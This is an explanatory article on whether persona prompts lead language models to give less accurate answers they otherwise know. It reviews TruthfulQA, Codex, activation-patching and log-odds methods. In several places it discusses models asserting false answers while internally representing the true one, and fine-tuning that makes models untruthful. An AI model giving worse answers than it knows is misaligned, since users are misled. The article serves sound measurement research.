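# Does persona prompting make language models choose less accurate answers when they have better ones available?

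## What it means for a persona to make a model choose a worse answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models adapted for conversation. A persona prompt is an instruction, placed before a question, that tells the model to answer as a particular person or kind of person, such as Charles Darwin, a physicist or a toddler. People use persona prompts for fiction, tutoring and simulated interviews, and also in the hope that a model told to be an expert will answer more like one.

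If an instruction can make a model answer like an expert, it may also make the model answer like someone who is wrong. A model that gives the right cause of the seasons when asked plainly might give a wrong one when told to be a toddler, even though its weights haven't changed. Testing for this effect requires saying what counts as an instance, which is hard to define because a wrong answer given in character could come from the character, from the extra text alone, or from the model lacking the right answer in the first place.

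### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything that stands before it.

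A decoding rule turns the model's probabilities into an answer. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature (T) sharpens or flattens the distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If one answer has probability 0.6 and its only competitor has 0.4, sampling picks the first answer 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% of the time at 0.2.

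The decoding rule affects what an experiment can detect. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so it still returns the right answer when a prompt lowers that answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.55, but may return a wrong one after a much smaller drop from 0.51 to 0.49. The quantity to measure is therefore the selection probability, the probability a model gives to an answer. Researchers either read it from the token probabilities or estimate it from repeated samples, and they can use it to calculate log-odds and similar measures of a shift.

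The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, developers produce a base model by adjusting the network until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, points out how much this requires. A network needs the procedure for long multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28. It also needs some model of the people writing on a web forum, with their goals and habits, to continue a thread there. In post-training, developers fine-tune the network on dialogues between a user and an assistant, and reinforce replies that are helpful and accurate. This second stage includes instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests.

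The baseline in persona experiments is a neutral prompt, the same question with no persona added. An instruction-tuned model already answers that prompt as the assistant character shaped by post-training. A persona prompt replaces that character or adds another on top of it.

A persona prompt such as "You are a ten-year-old" assigns the model an identity, so it also differs from a user description such as "I am ten years old." A simpler answer may be exactly what a ten-year-old user needs. The two kinds of prompt can blur because, in ordinary text, the wording of a question is evidence about where it appears and therefore about who will reply. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers truthfully when asked whether COVID vaccines are safe for humans and falsely when asked why the COVID vaccine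 is so deadly. The model was not assigned a persona, but the wording of the second question implied that the asker held a false belief, and the answer was consistent with that belief.

### Three conditions

The claim that a persona makes a model choose a worse answer then comes to this:

1. The correct answer is available: under a neutral prompt the model gives it reliably, by a test stated in advance.
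2. The persona prompt lowers the selection probability of that answer and raises that of a false or unhelpful one.
3. The drop is larger than the drop under a control prompt, which is added text of similar length with no relevant persona.

A persona makes a model "choose" a worse answer when it makes that answer more probable; the word doesn't imply deliberation. "Worse" means less accurate or less useful, even if the answer follows the instruction. A user who asks for a toddler's view of the seasons, for example, may be content with a toddler's mistake.

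The first condition distinguishes choosing a worse answer from not knowing a better one. Marks and colleagues draw a comparison with a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have known better and meant the character to be wrong, or may have believed it too. The sentence is the same in both cases, so we can only tell them apart by looking at what the author writes elsewhere. For a language model, the answer to the neutral prompt provides that evidence.

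A correct answer should count as available to a model only if its probability is above some threshold. Requiring only that it lie somewhere "within the model's distribution" is not enough. The exponential in the softmax formula is never zero, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every finite string of tokens. A ten-token string whose tokens each have a probability of one in a thousand has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which is tiny but still positive. Without a threshold, every sentence, true or false, would be available to every model, and ignorance would be impossible by definition.

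The threshold for saying that a model has a better answer available is a matter of judgement. One correct answer is weak evidence, because guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. Nine correct answers in ten samples is much stronger evidence, because independent guesses would do that well only about three times in 100,000. Even this can mislead if the model favours the second option whenever it is unsure, since it will then be consistently right on every question whose correct answer is listed second. Shuffling the options between samples deals with that, and rewording the question guards against answers that depend on a single phrase.

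A knowledge gap is the extreme case, in which the model does not produce the correct answer under any reasonable prompt tried. In intermediate cases, the model misses the correct answer under the neutral prompt but gives it under some other wording. If the model also misses it under a persona, the user has not lost a correct answer that the neutral prompt would have given.

Condition three is needed as well as condition two because a model's answers can get worse for reasons other than the persona. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.7 on every question in a set. A researcher draws one answer per question under the neutral prompt, keeps the questions the model got right, and asks those again. About 30% of the second answers will be wrong even if the prompt is unchanged. If the second prompt adds a persona, those errors will appear to be the persona's effect. Repeated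 sampling reduces this error, but it doesn't correct for the fact that almost any added text shifts a model's answers somewhat. If a persona lowers accuracy from 92% to 80%, and an irrelevant paragraph of the same length lowers it to 84%, only four of the twelve percentage points lost are due to the persona itself.

### Why one might expect the effect

The main reason for expecting personas to cost accuracy comes from pretraining. The training text has many authors, some careful and some not, and a network that predicts it well has to take account of who is writing. Treat the model, then, as if it first inferred a speaker s from the question q and the surrounding context c, and then answered as that speaker would. The probability of an answer y is

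P(y | q, c) = Σ_s P(s | q, c) · P(y | q, s)

that is, an average of what the various speakers would say, weighted by how probable each speaker is in this context.

In an example with just two speakers, a careful one answers a certain question correctly 95% of the time and a careless one does so 40% of the time. If the context gives the careful speaker a weight of 0.9, the model answers correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895. If a persona prompt lowers that weight to 0.3, the probability falls to 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.565. Accuracy drops by 33 percentage points because the careful speaker gets less weight, even though the model still has the knowledge that makes that speaker right 95% of the time.

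Shifting the odds from 9:1 in favour of the careful speaker to 3:7 requires context that is 21 times as probable coming from the careless speaker as from the careful one. A blunt instruction such as "you are a careless student" could plausibly supply that, while a faint hint might not. Reweighting can't take the model's accuracy below the careless speaker's 40%. If the careful speaker is no more accurate than that, reweighting has no effect, which is how this example represents a knowledge gap.

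Greedy decoding would miss this loss because the correct answer, at 56.5%, is still the most probable one. With a single wrong alternative, the greedy answer changes only if the careful speaker's weight drops below about 0.18. If the careless speaker's errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, at 20% each, the greedy answer never changes. A study that scores only greedy answers can therefore report no effect even when a third of sampled answers have gone from right to wrong.

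The formula is an idealisation. No component of the network is a list of speakers, and the second factor rests on the strong assumption that context matters only through the speaker it implies. Still, the formula is close to Marks and colleagues' proposed account of what training produces. In the formal statement of their persona selection model, a network learns a distribution over personas in pretraining, and each post-training dialogue then serves as evidence about which persona the assistant is. The result is still a distribution, so information supplied at the time of use continues to shift it. On this account, a persona prompt could therefore work on an instruction-tuned model as well as on a base model. Marks and colleagues do not claim that this explains everything an AI assistant does, or that a model always stays in character.

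### Probes, fine-tuning and invented arithmetic

Joshi and colleagues made the most direct attempt to test this idea. They use "persona" in their own sense, to mean a hidden variable that forms during training and groups similar authors. A truthful persona might cover both an encyclopaedia and a scientific journal, since both have a formal tone and cite sources. They hypothesise that a model distinguishes true statements from false ones partly by using these groups.

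Their first experiment tested whether the truthfulness of an answer is already determined before the model starts answering. They gave Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, the questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, and recorded the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Alpaca then answered using greedy decoding, and an automatic judge labeled each answer for truthfulness. They trained a linear classifier to predict these labels from the activations alone. Over 20 random splits of the data, its weighted F1 score peaked at about 65%. F1 combines how many of a classifier's positive predictions are correct with how many of the actual positives it finds. Activations from before the question began gave chance performance, and the score rose as the model read more of the question. The score reached 80% for history questions but only 55% for questions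 about stereotypes.

This fits the idea that a model selects a kind of speaker before it answers, but it also fits other explanations. A network might represent that a question is hard, or that it contains a false assumption, without representing any speaker. The 65% figure also leaves a lot unexplained.

In the second experiment, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning that blood type has no influence on personality, for example, doesn't teach the model whether one cold day refutes global warming. Yet truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to the automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human raters. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered these rates to 10% and 7%. Since the training examples could not have supplied the missing facts, many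 of the correct answers must already have been available to the model.

The paper notes that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false presupposition and "no" is often the right reply, so a model could improve its score by learning to contradict. It therefore includes a separate test of 83 questions about misconceptions. On these, truthful fine-tuning raised the human-rated score only from 54% to 59%, with margins of error above ten points on both figures, while untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%. The harm carried over to new questions more clearly than the benefit did. If this result holds up, the harm is the more relevant finding for personas, since the question is whether they make answers worse.

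The third experiment controlled what each "agent" believed by training a small, four-layer transformer on equations labelled with the agent that wrote them. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one, so the same symbol might mean addition for one agent and subtraction for another. In one version of the data, agents A and B used the true meaning of all four operators and agent C used the false meaning of all four. Agents D to G ranged from mostly false to mostly true on three operators, and the data never showed them using the fourth. When the model completed equations with that fourth operator, it gave true answers for G and false ones for D. In another version, no agent was consistently truthful or untruthful, and the probability the model gave the true answer was near zero in some runs and near one in others. Whether an agent's reliability carried over to new cases depended on the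 training data containing a recognisable class of reliable agents.

Joshi and colleagues then trained one linear classifier to read the true result of an equation from the network's internal state, and another to read the false result. For the mostly untruthful agent D, the classifiers recovered the true result 93% of the time and the false one 96%. For the truthful agent G, they recovered the true result 100% of the time and the false one 79%. Classifiers trained to find the result of an unrelated operation were right 45 to 48% of the time for D and about 25% for G. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the possible answers and then picks one according to the persona. If that holds for large models, "choosing a worse answer" describes what happens almost literally.

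The proposed mechanism is still very uncertain. The authors call their work on it preliminary and list three gaps: each agent was identified by an explicit token, whereas a real model would have to infer the agent from style and content; the true and false answers were about equally easy to compute; and the truthful agents agreed on nearly everything. Beyond those gaps, the fact that a classifier can read an answer from the activations does not establish that the network uses it. None of the three experiments involved a persona prompt.

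### Two early prompt experiments

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, already included prompts that hint at a speaker. The paper presented 817 questions that some people would answer falsely and tested them on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, using several prompts and greedy decoding. The "helpful" prompt presents the answers as those of a Professor Smith, who is instructed to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" prompt contains three sample answers in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. The default prompt contains a few ordinary trivia questions with correct answers. Human judges rated each reply for truth and informativeness.

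| Prompt (Lin and colleagues, GPT-3) | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Chat between two users | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| No prompt | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Default trivia | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Harmful | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

Most of the drop in the first column, from 58% to 12.5%, comes from differences in how often the model declines to answer, rather than from the persona. "I have no comment" counts as true, and the helpful prompt explicitly invites it. In the last column, the professor prompt scores three points higher than the default but slightly lower than no prompt at all.

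The harmful prompt reduced true and informative answers from 18.2% to 10.9%. Lin and colleagues write that the choice of prompt had no significant impact on this measure, but a seven-point difference over 817 questions is hard to attribute to chance. It is less clear how much of the drop is due to the conspiracy theorist persona, because prompts that imply no particular competence range from 18.2% to 24.0%. The third condition matters here because the drop is seven or thirteen points depending on which of those prompts is the baseline.

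The first condition also causes trouble. When building the benchmark, Lin and colleagues dropped candidate questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly under the default prompt, which left 437 questions that it did not reliably get right. They wrote the other 380 questions without this filter, and on those the harmful prompt lowered the average truth score from 0.284 to 0.157. The overall averages imply a drop of only about 0.05 on the filtered questions. So the prompt lowered scores more on the questions that had not been filtered to remove reliably correct answers, as one would expect from the mixture account. In a footnote, Lin and colleagues remark that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model really "knows" an answer it could give under a different prompt.

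A test on computer code comes closer to meeting the three conditions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public code. They distinguish an incompetent system, which cannot do a task, from one that is "capable" of it and "chooses" not to (quotation marks in the original). They count a model as capable if prompting, a little fine-tuning or a similar technique can bring out the behaviour. This standard is looser than requiring the answer to be available under a neutral prompt, because it also admits answers that appear only after further training.

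Codex attempted 158 short programming problems, each preceded by three worked examples. The examples were correct in one version and contained subtle bugs common in real code, such as a count that is off by one, in the other. Codex wrote worse programs after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size, although larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples. An instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" narrowed the gap slightly but did not close it. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do relatively worse, classes the result as unwanted imitation because buggy code in the training data tends to precede more buggy code, and a better predictor reproduces that pattern more faithfully.

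Here the correct examples act roughly as a control of equal length, which TruthfulQA lacked. Chen and colleagues raise the objection that strange input may leave the model unable to write good code in that setting. They think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because public code is full of such bugs and so the input is not strange.

Buggy code in a prompt can certainly make a model's answers worse even if the model isn't imitating a bad programmer. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), four smaller models had to complete partly written functions. They solved 41% to 55% of the problems on the first attempt when the given code was sound, but only 0.5% to 3% when it contained a potential bug, which was fewer than when they started from nothing. They often continued as though the code were sound. A correct solution in that task had to work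 around the bug, because the bug was inside the function being completed. In the Codex test, the bugs were in other, finished functions and didn't make a correct solution harder to write, so imitation is the more likely explanation there. Neither test assigned the model an identity, so both are evidence about context in general and only indirectly about personas.

### Reasons to expect something else

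There are at least three reasonable grounds to doubt that persona prompts do what the mixture-of-speakers account predicts, and they need different tests.

A persona may change only a model's style. Developers reward accurate answers throughout post-training, whatever the tone, and a model told to be a pirate may well give the right capital city in a pirate's accent. In the formula, the speakers would then differ in wording but agree on the facts, so shifting weight between them would not change the answer's accuracy, and condition two would fail. Scoring has to use the content of the answer or the letter of the chosen option, because the probability of the exact string "Paris" falls when the model prefers "It be Paris, matey", although the answer is the same. It also has to separate what a model asserts from what it represents internally. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*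 (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used truth probes, which are classifiers trained to read truth from a model's activations, and found that role-play shifts the assertions more than the internal representation. A false assertion is still a worse answer for the user, even if the internal representation shifts less.

A second doubt is that a persona may lower accuracy through interference. The added text and the need to keep up a character may make a model worse at working out an answer, whoever the character is. Accuracy would then fall without the model choosing the persona's answer over a better one. If interference is the cause, an expert persona should reduce accuracy about as much as a novice persona, and so should an unrelated paragraph about the weather. The mixture account predicts that the novice persona will reduce accuracy more and produce errors like those a novice would make.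 Control prompts and a comparison of several personas can distinguish the two explanations, though both processes may operate at once.

The remaining objection is almost the opposite, that models cannot suppress correct answers. To make a convincing mistake, a model has to avoid an answer that both stages of training favour and produce the error that a child or layperson would actually make. It may instead open with "I'm only five" and then explain the tilt of the Earth's axis correctly. The careless speaker in the example would then be right 90% of the time rather than 40%, and no change in the weights could do much harm. Unlike the claim about style, this objection concerns characters whose ignorance is part of the instruction, so a correct answer is a failure to play the part. It has at least one exception, since the Darwin persona in Sturgeon and colleagues, set in 1882, denies all knowledge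 of DNA. But a denial is perhaps the easiest case, because the model only has to withhold a fact without inventing a plausible error.

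## One-word personas and the probability of the correct option

A persona prompt usually adds a sentence or more to a question, so the extra text alone could change the answers. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) avoided this problem by changing only the adjective in an instruction such as "You are a good student". They placed the instruction before each question in MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They report using 14,024 questions, but the counts in their appendix add up to 14,042.

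The student prompts used 16 adjectives. Four name racial or national groups (Asian, Indian, African, British), four are colours (white, black, brown, yellow), four are compliments (good, intelligent, bright, sharp) and four are insults (bad, dull, stupid, dumb). Every adjective is a single token, so the student prompts have the same length and grammar. The baseline, "You are a helpful assistant", is only roughly neutral because it also changes the noun and is itself a role.

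Poonia and Jain did most of the work on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, an open model from Meta with about a billion parameters, because they had little computing power. They repeated parts of the study on two other very small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

The experimenters began the model's reply with "The best answer is", so that the next token had to be the answer letter. They then read the probability of the correct letter from a single pass through the network, without sampling. On average, the model gave the correct letter 0.0027 less probability when the prompt described the student with an insult than when it used a compliment (t = 11.7). The racial and colour words produced no consistent pattern.

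### How so small a difference can be significant

A t statistic is a mean difference divided by its standard error, which is how much the mean would typically vary by chance from one set of questions to another. The standard error here is therefore 0.0027 / 11.7, or about 0.00023. Poonia and Jain do not say what they counted as one observation. If each observation was one of the 14,042 questions, the differences had a standard deviation of about 0.00023 × √14,042 = 0.027, ten times their mean.

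The comparison is this sensitive because it is paired, meaning that both personas answer the same questions. The probability of the correct letter is near one on some questions and near zero on others, but most of that variation cancels when one persona's probability is subtracted from the other's. If the personas had instead answered different sets of 14,042 questions, with each answer scored only as right or wrong, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.006 at 50% accuracy, more than twice the effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends both question-level differences and next-token probabilities to reduce the standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing and averaging let a controlled experiment detect differences several times smaller.

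The t statistic is evidence that the mean change is not zero, but it doesn't show how the change is spread over the questions. The probability of the correct option might fall by 0.0027 on every question, or by 0.27 on one question in a hundred and not at all on the rest, or it might rise a lot on many questions and fall a lot on many others, so that the changes nearly cancel out. Poonia and Jain's counts of right and wrong answers for ten pairs of personas fit the last description best. The table gives seven of the pairs for the one-billion-parameter Llama model.

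| Pair (Poonia and Jain) | Only the first correct | Only the second correct | Flips | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad | 272 | 245 | 517 | 27 |
| Good, sharp | 71 | 72 | 143 | −1 |
| Dumb, bad | 237 | 255 | 492 | −18 |
| White, black | 188 | 157 | 345 | 31 |
| African, British | 197 | 195 | 392 | 2 |
| Helpful assistant, Asian | 262 | 227 | 489 | 35 |
| Helpful assistant, white | 300 | 246 | 546 | 54 |

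Changing "good" to "bad" changed whether the answer was correct on 517 questions, or 3.7% of the set. Of these, 272 went from right to wrong and 245 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. Reporting accuracy alone would miss nearly all of these changes.

The flips alone are weak evidence that "bad" does harm. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 272 to 245 would occur by chance about one time in four. The largest imbalance, 300 to 246 between the helpful assistant and the white student, would occur about one time in fifty. But with ten pairs to compare, at least one imbalance that large would occur by chance in about one study in five. The probabilities show a difference that the flips don't because they also reflect small changes on questions whose answer stays the same.

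The pair "dumb" and "bad" is a rough control because both words describe a poor student. Swapping them flipped 492 questions, almost as many as swapping "good" for "bad", so most of the flips between "good" and "bad" probably have little to do with ability. But "good" and "sharp" differ on only 143 questions. The number of flips evidently depends a lot on which word is changed, so a study that relies on a single control prompt may subtract far too many or too few flips as unrelated to ability.

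It is also unclear whether the model had the correct answers available. It answered about half of the questions correctly, and the study had no separate test to identify which of those answers were guesses.

### Tracing one word through the network

Poonia and Jain mainly wanted to find out which parts of the network cause the adjective to change the model's answer. These models are stacks of layers, 16 in the smaller Llama, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the information at each position separately. The numbers these parts produce as the model processes a prompt are called its activations.

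Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activations with the saved ones. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carried information about the landmark. Patching components that only represent that the text is in English, or that a place name should come next, has no effect because the two prompts share those features.

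For "good" and "bad", Poonia and Jain took the 272 questions that the model got right as a good student and wrong as a bad one. They ran the "good" prompt and saved the activations. They then ran the "bad" prompt, replaced the output of one component with its saved version, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. They repeated this for each MLP and attention layer and for all ten pairs. To score a patch they used the relative logit difference:

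Δ_r = [l_correct(P) − l_correct(C)] − [μ(l_ABCD(P)) − μ(l_ABCD(C))]

Here l is a logit (a token's score before softmax), P is the patched run, C is the unpatched "bad" run, and μ is the mean over the four letters. Suppose a patch raises the correct letter's logit by 0.5 and lowers each of the other three by 0.1. The mean rises by 0.05, so Δ_r is 0.45. Subtracting the mean makes sense because adding the same amount to all four logits would leave their relative probabilities unchanged. It also gives credit to a component that lowers the wrong letters' logits. The second measure is how often a patch made the correct letter the most probable one.

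MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects across all ten pairs. In the first MLP layer, replacing the output only at the adjective's position had nearly as much effect as replacing it at every position. In later layers, replacing it only at that position had little effect. Poonia and Jain also measured each MLP layer's direct effect by changing only what it adds to the network's final sum. Only MLP layers near the end had a direct effect, so the early layers must act through later ones. Poonia and Jain propose that the early layers build a fuller representation of the persona, which the middle attention layers use. Results for the larger Llama were similar, but Qwen also had large effects at its 18th MLP layer and its first attention layer, which they do not explain.

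Part of this result follows from how a transformer works. The student prompts differ at one position, and attention is the only route from there to the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. The experiment's new finding is the rough depth at which the word's influence moves. Poonia and Jain also argue that early MLP layers process meaning as well as syntax, partly because patching between "good" and "sharp" had little effect. That interpretation is plausible, but patching would also have little effect if the two words entered the network with similar numerical representations.

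Their claim about bias is harder to accept. Patching activations from the helpful assistant's run into the Asian student's run improved the answers, which they take as a sign that the affected components introduce a bias that hampers reasoning. But they had selected the 262 questions that the assistant got right and the Asian student got wrong, so any patch that made the student's run more like the assistant's would tend to improve the answers. On the 227 questions that the student got right and the assistant got wrong, the same patch would tend to make the answers worse.

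The direction of patching also limits what Poonia and Jain's results can show. They used only denoising, Heimersheim and Nanda's term for copying from the successful run into the failed one, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore an answer. Copying the other way, called noising, tests whether the component is necessary. If an answer depends on two components together, restoring either one alone won't recover it, so denoising can miss both. The results are good causal evidence that a persona word influences the answer along a particular route, but they don't establish that the model still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one.

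### The log-odds shift

The relative logit difference compares the correct option with the average of all four. To describe what a persona does to a single question, it is easier to compare the correct answer with its main rival. Consider a four-option question with these probabilities:

| Prompt | Correct answer | Main rival | Other two options | Log-odds of correct against rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
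| Neutral | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | ln(0.60 / 0.25) = 0.88 |
| Control | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.15 | ln(0.57 / 0.28) = 0.71 |
| Persona | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | ln(0.35 / 0.50) = −0.36 |

The log-odds fall from 0.88 with the neutral prompt to −0.36 with the persona, a shift of about −1.23 when calculated from unrounded values. The control prompt produces a shift of −0.16, so the persona's net effect is −1.07. Subtracting the control log-odds from the persona log-odds gives the same number, since the neutral value cancels. The neutral prompt is still necessary for checking that the correct answer was available.

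Researchers have to name the rival option in advance. If they compare the correct answer with all three wrong options together, the odds go from 0.60:0.40 to 0.35:0.65, and the shift is −1.02 instead of −1.23. Using one rival is better for testing a specific prediction, such as that a child persona will pick the mistake children make, but using all the wrong options is safer if the errors might fall on any of them.

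In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) define a persona effect in the same way, as the change in log-odds between two answers when one attribute of the persona changes. They measured 57 attributes in open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on questions about opinions, decisions and social judgement. Further training of the base models multiplied the average size of the effects by between 0.76 and 4.96, so a shift of −1 may be large for one model and ordinary for another. The size of a shift also depends on the sampling temperature, since a temperature of 0.5 doubles every log-odds value.

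Log-odds are useful because they put confident and uncertain answers on one scale. In a choice between two answers, a shift of −1 takes an answer with a probability of 0.97 from log-odds of 3.48 to 2.48. Its probability falls five percentage points to 0.92, and it remains the more likely answer. The same shift takes an answer with a probability of 0.60 from log-odds of 0.41 to −0.59. Its probability falls 24 points to 0.36, which makes the other answer more likely.

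With greedy decoding, a log-odds shift of −1 flips only answers whose neutral probability lies between 0.50 and 0.73. Confident answers rarely flip, although under sampling the error rate on the first answer rises from 3% to 8%. The number of flips a study finds therefore depends heavily on how many of its questions are close calls. A weak model on a hard exam, as in Poonia and Jain's study, will have many. The average loss of probability in that study was only 0.0027, which on an evenly balanced question corresponds to a log-odds shift of about −0.01, a hundredth of the shift in the worked example.

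The log-odds shift can miss an increase in refusals. Suppose a persona makes the model say "I don't know" half the time and otherwise leaves its preferences alone. The probability of the correct answer falls from 0.60 to 0.30, and that of the rival from 0.25 to 0.125. The model is less helpful, but it still favours the correct answer over the rival by 2.4 to 1, so the shift is zero. To distinguish refusing more often from favouring a wrong answer, a study needs to report the probabilities of the correct answer, a wrong answer, and neither. Poonia and Jain's design can't make this distinction because it forces the model to continue after "The best answer is", where a refusal hardly fits.

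### When the letter is a poor guide to the answer

All of this assumes that the probability of a letter reflects how likely the model is to give that answer. This assumption can fail in several ways, and a persona can make some of these failures worse.

The answer indicated by a model's first token often differs from the one it goes on to write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave MMLU questions to six instruction-tuned models and compared the most probable first letter with the option chosen in the written reply. The two differed on 9% of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and on 51% for the smallest Llama 2 chat model. That Llama model scored 41% by written answers and 35% by first tokens. It refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, but its first-token probabilities still yielded a letter. The models date from 2023, and the mismatch was smaller in the larger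 ones. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise finds that written answers generally score higher on MMLU.

First-token scoring can misread a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", because the first token is a valid letter but the wrong one. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, reduced the problem by writing an opening phrase into the model's reply, as Poonia and Jain also did. On MMLU this raised the first-token score of Gemma 2 9B from 34% to 72%. A persona can easily change how a reply opens, for example by adding a greeting or a bit of dialect, so researchers who omit the phrase could mistake a change in style for a loss of more than half the model's accuracy. However, the phrase also suppresses refusals and hedges that the persona might otherwise produce.

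A model's vocabulary may contain one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that published studies differ in which they score. A researcher who scores the less natural token may be comparing very small probabilities.

The order of the options also affects the result. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributes this mainly to a preference for particular letters and partly to one for particular positions in the list. A persona that strengthened the model's preference for the letter A would raise the probability of the correct answer when that answer was labeled A and lower it otherwise, even if the model understood the question the same way.

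Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once in every position. They tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and found that the less accurate a model was, the more often its choice depended on the order, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Within a benchmark, the choice changed mainly on questions whose two leading options were close in probability. A small persona effect can also change the choice on these questions.

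The remedy is to use every rotation under each prompt and average the log-odds. Poonia and Jain describe no such rotation, so a difference in letter preference between "good" and "bad" could account for part of their 0.0027. Newer models may also favor some positions over others. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, finds that the preference for the first option has largely gone in frontier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still avoid the last option in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark tested.

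Scoring the full text of an answer avoids the use of option letters. *Layer of Truth* (2025) adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in the correct answer and subtracts the total for a false one. Longer answers tend to get lower totals, but if the same two answers are used under both prompts, most of that effect cancels out when measuring how much the difference changes between prompts.

Differences in wording don't cancel so easily. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, showed that different ways of writing the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", divide its probability between them. The listed wording can then have a lower probability than a wrong answer with fewer synonyms. They correct for this by comparing each option's probability given the question with its probability in that kind of task without the question. The pirate's "It be Paris, matey"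 takes probability from "Paris" in the same way.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition from unlisted answers cannot change the chosen option if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the leading options have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.25, the first stays ahead as long as the unlisted answers total less than 0.15, though the log-odds can still be inaccurate.

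Models that reason before answering pose a more basic problem, and this now includes most of the leading ones. The probability of an answer y is then an average over all the reasoning r that the model might write:

P(y | q) = Σ_r P(r | q) · P(y | q, r)

The probability of a single token doesn't show how likely a model is to choose the correct option. The first token's probability mostly reflects how the reasoning will begin. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested this by forcing models to begin with each of their 20 most probable first tokens in turn. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one of these tokens, but was about equally likely to reach the correct answer from any of them. The final letter's probability doesn't help either, because the model has usually stated its conclusion by then and the letter repeats it.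 The only practical way to estimate the probability of the correct option is to sample complete replies and count the answers.

### Sampling when probabilities are hidden

Researchers also have to sample when a company's interface hides the token probabilities. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini did not provide them at the time and that ChatGPT listed only the five most probable tokens. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) used OpenAI's list of the 20 most probable tokens and gave any missing answer the lowest probability on the list. The missing answer's true probability can't be higher than that, so this method makes the model look less certain than it is.

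Asking a model to state probabilities is not a good substitute for measuring its token probabilities. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models to predict how a given national group would answer survey questions. The option a model gave the highest percentage in its text differed from the one with the highest token probability on 37% of the questions.

Sampling replies gives a valid but noisy estimate of an answer's probability. With 20 replies, an answer whose true probability is 0.60 has a standard error of 0.11. The drop from 0.60 to 0.35 in the worked example would then be only about 1.6 standard errors, and showing it clearly on a single question takes around 100 replies per prompt. Averaging over many questions shrinks the errors, but detecting a very small effect still takes many replies. If the model had a 0.5 probability of answering each of the 14,042 MMLU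 questions correctly, measuring a difference of 0.0027 with a standard error a third of that size would take about 44 replies per question under each prompt. That is more than 1.2 million replies in all, whereas reading the token probabilities takes two passes per question.

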